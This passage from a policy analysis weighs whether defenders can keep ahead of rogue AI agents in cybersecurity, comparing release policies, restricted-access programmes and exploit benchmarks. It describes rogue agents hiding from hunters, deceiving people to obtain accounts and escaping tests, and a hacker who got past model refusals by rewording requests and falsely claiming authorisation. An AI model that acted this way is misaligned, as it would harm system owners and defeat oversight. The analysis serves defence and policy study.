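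The result may not carry over to other kinds of attack either. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the effect of investment varied greatly between military technologies, and that some, such as missiles, probably favoured offence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI for defence can also speed up attacks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean several things, including the cost of an attack, its difficulty and the damage it does. It also questions how useful it is to ask which side the balance favours, since the aim is to move it towards defence in either case. For rogue agents, it makes more sense to ask about one task at a time.

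### If the lag fell to zero

The lag may already be close to zero on some tasks. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November 2026. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* includes a table of results, most without independent confirmation.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
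| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 91.0 | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 34.5 | 42.4 |

The open-weight model matched the best closed models at running a computer, which is much of what a rogue agent does, but was well behind them at writing exploits. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights. Even so, Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the model came within a few points of Mythos 5 on a key benchmark.

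GPT-6 Astra scored 100 on ExploitBench, the maximum, so open-weight models can eventually match it on that test even if frontier models keep improving. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* argues that a ceiling on performance itself would remove the defenders' performance advantage. Whether defenders could still protect themselves would then depend on whether the capability naturally favours attack or defence.

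In the lag-and-delay model, a lag of zero puts the agents *d* months ahead of every defence. That is too pessimistic, because defenders have advantages that don't come from their models. Let *s* be the number of months of model progress that these advantages are worth on a given task. Defenders then hold out if

*L* + *s* > *d*.

With no lag and a three-month delay, *s* has to be more than three months. Nobody has measured *s*, and it could be negative for a task in which attackers need to find only one vulnerability. The closest evidence is from experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, in which defenders did well against an attacker with the same model, so *s* was probably substantial there.

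Defenders would keep most of their advantage in computing power. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of a large data centre gave them 5.4 long runs for each run by the rogue fleet. If a better model makes each of their runs worth six to eight of the agents', those 5.4 runs are worth 32 to 43. With the same model on both sides, defenders would have 5,000 processors against the agents' 500, or ten runs for every one.

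Defenders would also still own the networks, so they could configure them before the agents arrived, read the logs and switch machines off. They could sign contracts and obtain court orders in their own names, while an agent has to deceive someone to get most accounts and risks exposure each time. Defenders could also cooperate openly. For example, a bank that recognises a rogue agent's pattern of payments can describe it to every other bank. Agents can share discoveries too, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, but defenders may also find a message board that is open to many agents.

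Defenders would lose warning time first. Today they can study a frontier model for months before rogue agents have anything similar. With no lag, they would have to rely on forecasts alone, and the adaptation buffer would shrink from *L* + *w* to *w*.

Defenders would also be the first to find a flaw less often. If both sides use the same model and defenders search a program ten times as fast, defenders have a 10/11 (91 per cent) chance of finding any given flaw first. Out of 271 flaws like those in Firefox, attackers would find about 25 first, or about 135 if both sides searched at the same speed. If only the defenders' model could find such flaws, attackers would find none until a repair revealed one.

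The third advantage the defender loses is better judgement. A hunter with a better model can recognise a suspicious account from evidence that the agent using it didn't think to hide. If both use the same model, the agent can predict what the hunter will look for by asking itself what it would look for, and avoid leaving that evidence. Extra computing power may not make up for this, since it helped little in Kassianik and colleagues' investigations. But a defender with the same model can also run thousands of copies of it and study how they try to hide.

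This would change little for many organisations. If the lag closed because open-weight models caught up, a hospital without access to restricted models would get a frontier model at the same time as the agents did. The companies and governments that now have the best models would lose the most.

### Does a lead of a few months still protect anyone?

Schneier on Security argues that any technical advantage of the American companies is now worth only a few months and that trying to control the spread of these abilities is futile. On this view, the lead offers little protection by itself, but defenders still need the most capable models available because newer models will attack software that was largely written by older ones. In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn warns that anyone with some savings can run GLM-5.3 Flash day and night with hardly any human involvement, so attackers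 can repeat attacks automatically. Kumari reports that one exploit Anthropic's researchers built with this model cost $20.40.

The lag-and-delay model only partly supports this pessimism. A six-month lead is plenty for a browser maker that ships updates every week, but almost no use to an organisation that needs a year to make repairs. Such organisations would gain more from faster repairs than from a slightly longer lead.

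Others favour resilience. AI as Normal Technology recommends identifying specific dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, and investing in defences against each, instead of treating every rogue agent as catastrophic. It is cautiously optimistic that companies can keep control of their own agents as capabilities grow. It is less sure about malicious users of open-weight models, and accepts that better agents could give attackers the advantage in hacking. It therefore calls for urgent investment, and doesn't claim that existing defences are enough.

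Mozilla is more confident in *The zero-days are numbered*. It argues that for years, the most browser makers could hope for was to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, but now "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." This makes sense if a program has a limited number of flaws and defenders can find nearly all of them. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks, which cost $1,000 each, are a reason to doubt that Mozilla had reached that point by October. However, they used a flaw that Mozilla removed within days of the last version tested.

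Some improvements would remain useful even if defenders had no lead, because an attacker with a better model still can't use a flaw that doesn't exist. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical components in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent many common flaws, and adding protections that make whole types of exploit unworkable. These changes take a long time, so the months when defenders still have better models are a good time to make them.

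In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects AI to favour defenders for new software, but points out that many connected household devices have no security team behind them and that some can't be patched at all. For the unpatchable devices, *d* is infinite, so no finite lead is enough. Someone has to replace them, disconnect them or put them behind equipment that blocks attacks, and in most homes it isn't clear who would do this.

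## Whether withholding the strongest models helps defence

If defenders need a few months to make repairs, an AI company can give them that time by letting them use a new model before anyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this in 2026. The company gives its strongest model to selected defenders, who use it to find and fix flaws in widely used software, and opens it to more people later, when there should be fewer flaws left to exploit. This works only if the repairs reach users before attackers get a similar model.

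Arguments about restricting AI often mix up four policies. A company can withhold a model from everyone but its own staff. It can limit access to users whose identity and work it has checked. It can release the model to everyone but make it refuse dangerous requests. Or it can publish the weights. In June 2026, Anthropic followed the second and third policies with nearly the same model. According to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, Fable 5 was the public version, while Anthropic reserved Mythos 5, which had different guardrails, for security and scientific organisations.

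### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations whose software much of the world depends on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. The software developer Willison (2026) supported keeping the model from the general public.

About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations as partners in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers.

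Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, which is the most important figure. It does publish figures for a separate effort, in which it scans open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May totals for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

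| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and the number of patched ones by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the remaining 4,458 reports. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the reports are wrong and Anthropic misses some repairs. But a flaw counts as patched once a repair exists, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

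Anthropic says serious bugs take two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only bugs already patched, it leaves out the slowest cases, just as published detection times leave out undetected agents. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send bug reports more slowly.

Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, early access was less useful to the partners than Anthropic claimed. Outside tests give more support to Mythos's lead at writing exploits than to its claimed lead at finding flaws.

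In November, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries but marked only 15 as fixed. The ledger shows about a third of the 629 repairs Anthropic claims. The reason is unclear, but it may be that Anthropic keeps most details of a flaw out of the ledger until the agreed period of secrecy ends.

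Comparing Garrity's 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, about 0.6 per cent, is too harsh on the maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Most of the possible flaws are still waiting for a person to check them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94 per cent to be real. To go faster, Anthropic sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without that check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Of those, 19 described no vulnerability, and he had confirmed six as real but minor. Stenberg had already seen security reports double in a year, according to the Atlantic Council.

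Code owners fix flaws faster when they search for them themselves. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November, though the customers' flaws may have been less serious than those in the table. Opus 4.7 was generally available, so having people ready to fix the code may matter more than having the most restricted model.

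Microsoft's patch record gives a rough idea of how long a large partner takes to fix flaws. The company had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, up from about 100 a month the year before, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). About half of them came in October and November. Outsiders can't tell how many of the fixed flaws Mythos Preview found. If it found a large share, many of the repairs came six or seven months after Glasswing began, and two or three months after attackers could download GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

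Most unrepaired flaws will probably never hurt anyone. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws attackers are known to use. In an interview with Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that the number of exploited flaws had not grown in the first half of the year, although the number of known flaws had. Repairing 12 per cent of flaws could therefore be enough if the repairs covered those that attackers would use. However, Garrity's figures end before the release of GLM-5.3.

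### OpenAI's trusted access and Daybreak

OpenAI has spread its models more widely. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified defenders models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak combines this access with tools for scanning and repairing code. By June, OpenAI had arrangements with governments including those of Australia, France and Japan. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) also lists more than 25 security vendors and consultancies, which can build GPT-5.5 into their products. A hospital that buys such a product gets some of the model's help without applying for access.

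OpenAI's repair figures look far better than Anthropic's, but the two companies' totals aren't comparable. OpenAI's are mostly findings that organisations can fix in their own code, and it gave no breakdown by severity. Its scanning tool, Codex Security, had covered more than 30,000 codebases since March. People had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and automatic checks had counted more than 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI's results in open-source software look more like Anthropic's. OpenAI says its Patch the Planet project, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, found hundreds of issues in 19 projects and merged dozens of patches.

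In August, OpenAI split its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the external filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defenders. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed advanced requests, such as writing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login.

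| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself had also learned to refuse them. A defender therefore needs Red access to attack its own network the way a rogue agent would. The test doesn't show how Blue would handle the jobs OpenAI recommends it for, such as analysing malicious software or investigating a break-in.

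OpenAI itself also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for flaws. It found more than 400 in the core of one popular operating system, three critical ones in a database and at least five in a mobile operating system. The only repair OpenAI reported was for a flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. It was still working with the owners of the other software, so this was an early count of repairs, but here too finding flaws was much faster than fixing them.

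### When hosted models refused to help

The best evidence against restrictions comes from Hugging Face's response to the July attack. Its security team first sent the attackers' logs to hosted frontier models, but the providers' filters blocked the logs because they were full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face said the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it also didn't have to send any stolen passwords outside the company. OpenAI confirms that the team was already using open models when OpenAI contacted it.

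David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that defenders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports both reactions and notes that Delangue's business is built around open models. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own report, writing that the case was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

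Sacks and Delangue were also speaking before it became public that most of the agents ran an unreleased OpenAI model. Hugging Face's defenders could not use the model because OpenAI had withheld it, but agents running it still reached Hugging Face's servers.

Refusals can also fail to stop attackers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the model complied after he reworded the request less aggressively and insisted that he had permission to test the system.

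So filters stopped a defender who had real evidence but let through a criminal who made up a story. The text of a request often doesn't show whether the sender is a defender, so providers can judge better if they know who is asking. This is the main reason to vet users. OpenAI had a vetting programme before the July attack, so a security team approved in advance might have avoided Hugging Face's problem, but applying during a weekend break-in is too late. Hugging Face recommends that defenders set up a capable model on their own machines before an attack, which also protects them if a provider loses the right to offer its model.

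### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had just lost that right for 18 days. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

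The US government apparently believed that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a program and fix its flaws. It added that GPT-5.5 could do the same and that defenders used this ability every day. This is only Anthropic's side of the dispute.

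Security teams that used either model lost access to it, wherever they were. But the order did not cover older models, and it seems not to have covered Mythos Preview, which the Glasswing partners used. On 19 June, WireByte's *US Order Halts Global Access to Anthropic's AI Model* (2026) reported that some early testers, including the security firms Dragos and Cisco, still had preview access. Major news organisations don't appear to have confirmed this, though it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that its other models were unaffected.

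On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) notes that it was unclear which ones. The Commerce Department listed them in an annex to its letter and kept the controls in place for everyone else (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). A water company in Ohio might have got the model back after two weeks, while one in Portugal had to wait until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. In a notice quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic promised to begin restoring access the next day, and Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July (Bove, 2026).

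The direct damage was probably small. Fable 5 had come out only that month, so few security teams can have depended on it, and nobody appears to have documented a break-in that it would have prevented. But the order did not stop rogue agents from using open-weight models or other companies' hosted ones. It also showed that defenders who rely on a hosted model can lose it within hours through no fault of their own.

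### What early access can achieve

Suppose a software company uses a new model to find a flaw on day 0. The company takes two weeks to write the repair, and a hospital takes another 90 days to install it, so the hospital is safe on day 104. If attackers get the same model on day 0 and need two days to build an exploit, the hospital is exposed for 102 days. If restricted release keeps the model from attackers for four months, the hospital will have installed the repair before they get it, so it benefits from the restriction without using the model itself.

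The benefit shrinks if attackers can use the patch to find the flaw it fixes. They could attack on day 16 with an older model, and the hospital would be exposed for 88 days even with the four-month head start. This was less of a danger in April, when open-weight models were poor at writing exploits. By November, Google had found at least one criminal operation that turns newly released patches into working attacks without human involvement, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Defenders now have to install patches much faster to get the full benefit of early access.

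Wider access would also make the model easier to misuse and to distil. Attackers can start using a new model the day it becomes available, while a hospital first has to arrange staff, money and downtime.

Restricted release helps less with weaknesses specific to one organisation, because somebody has to search each network separately. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools. If 200,000 need it, the roughly 200 in Glasswing by June were about one in a thousand. OpenAI expanded its vendor programme because security vendors can reach many of the others (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026), but a clinic that buys no security products would still be left out.

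Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed also gives limited protection. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have several times seen AI tools find a security bug and another researcher then find it independently. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. VulnCheck likewise warned that attackers may find some of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog before Anthropic reports them.

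### Do open-weight models make the debate pointless?

Uren thinks that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He was commenting on a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

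Uren's main example doesn't quite support this, because the hacker who broke into 14 companies used hosted models. He says the hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a local machine. That may be true of simple attacks, but nobody has repeated the break-ins with Qwen to check. Uren also acknowledged in June that attackers could not simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign unaided.

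But he was right about the direction. At the start of June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Governments can't rely on restrictions to keep such abilities from rogue agents for good.

Withholding the strongest models can still give defenders months to prepare, which is all that Glasswing was designed to do. The four months before GLM-5.3 appeared were enough for Mozilla's repairs to Firefox, but they didn't help people whose routers no longer get updates from the manufacturer. Most of the open-source projects in Anthropic's scan could have benefited from the delay, but mostly didn't, because their maintainers had no time to write the repairs.

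Z.ai tried the same idea for a much shorter time when it delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Anthropic estimates that patching one serious bug takes two weeks on average, so a partner who found a flaw on the first day might have finished the patch just as the weights came out, leaving users no time to install it. A delay of four to six weeks would have given many well-run organisations time to install the patch before the release, but it would also have reduced Z.ai's lead over competitors.

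The two weeks may have been more useful for preparing to catch agents that run GLM-5.3. Defenders could run copies of the model as agents in a closed network and record how they scan machines, name their accounts and recover from errors. They could use what they learned without waiting for anyone else to install a patch. If other open-weight developers followed Z.ai's example, cloud providers could have records of each model's behaviour ready on the day it became public.

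### Comparing the four policies

| Policy | Example from 2026 | Effect on defenders | Effect on rogue agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | The unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack | Only the developer can use it | No access, unless the model escapes or someone steals it |
| Limit it to vetted users | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6-Cyber | Strong help for those approved | Access only through a stolen or fraudulent account |
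| Release it with refusals | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Help for nearly everyone, but it may fail during an attack | Useful for ordinary work until the provider cuts it off |
| Publish the weights | GLM-5.3 | Private use without outside filters, for those with the hardware | Permanent access, with removable safeguards |

Withholding a model doesn't protect against an agent that escapes from the developer's own tests, and it leaves outside defenders with weaker models when that happens. The developer can reduce this disadvantage by searching important software for vulnerabilities itself and reporting them to the owners, as Anthropic does. The owners still have to write the fixes, so a developer that withholds its model should probably pay for some of that work.

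Vetting gives defenders the most help for the least risk, but the risk grows with the number of users. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1 per cent chance each month of losing control of an account. With 200 organisations, there is an 18 per cent chance each month that at least one loses control of an account. With 200,000, about 200 would do so each month. A rogue agent with such an account would have a frontier model that rarely refuses. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, which makes theft harder. A sensible compromise would be to give many organisations the equivalent of Blue access and reserve Red access for a few.

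Refusals do less to stop a rogue agent than they seem to, because the agent can present its work as an authorised test or send the criminal steps to an open-weight model. They were more useful against distillation, where Fable's safeguards spoiled Z.ai's attempt to copy Fable's hacking ability. How much refusals hinder defenders depends mostly on whether defenders can get approval before an emergency.

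Publishing weights did in a sense solve Hugging Face's problem, since Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 the month before. But it is the only policy that a company can't reverse. How much it helps rogue agents depends on what they can already download. In June, publishing Mythos 5 would have raised the best open-weight score on ExploitBench from about 24 per cent to 78 per cent. In November, after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would have raised the best score only from about 75 per cent to 78 per cent. Different testers produced these scores, but they suggest that most of the benefit of keeping Mythos 5's weights private had gone within five months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on the same test, so publishing its weights would still give rogue agents considerable capability that they don't have.
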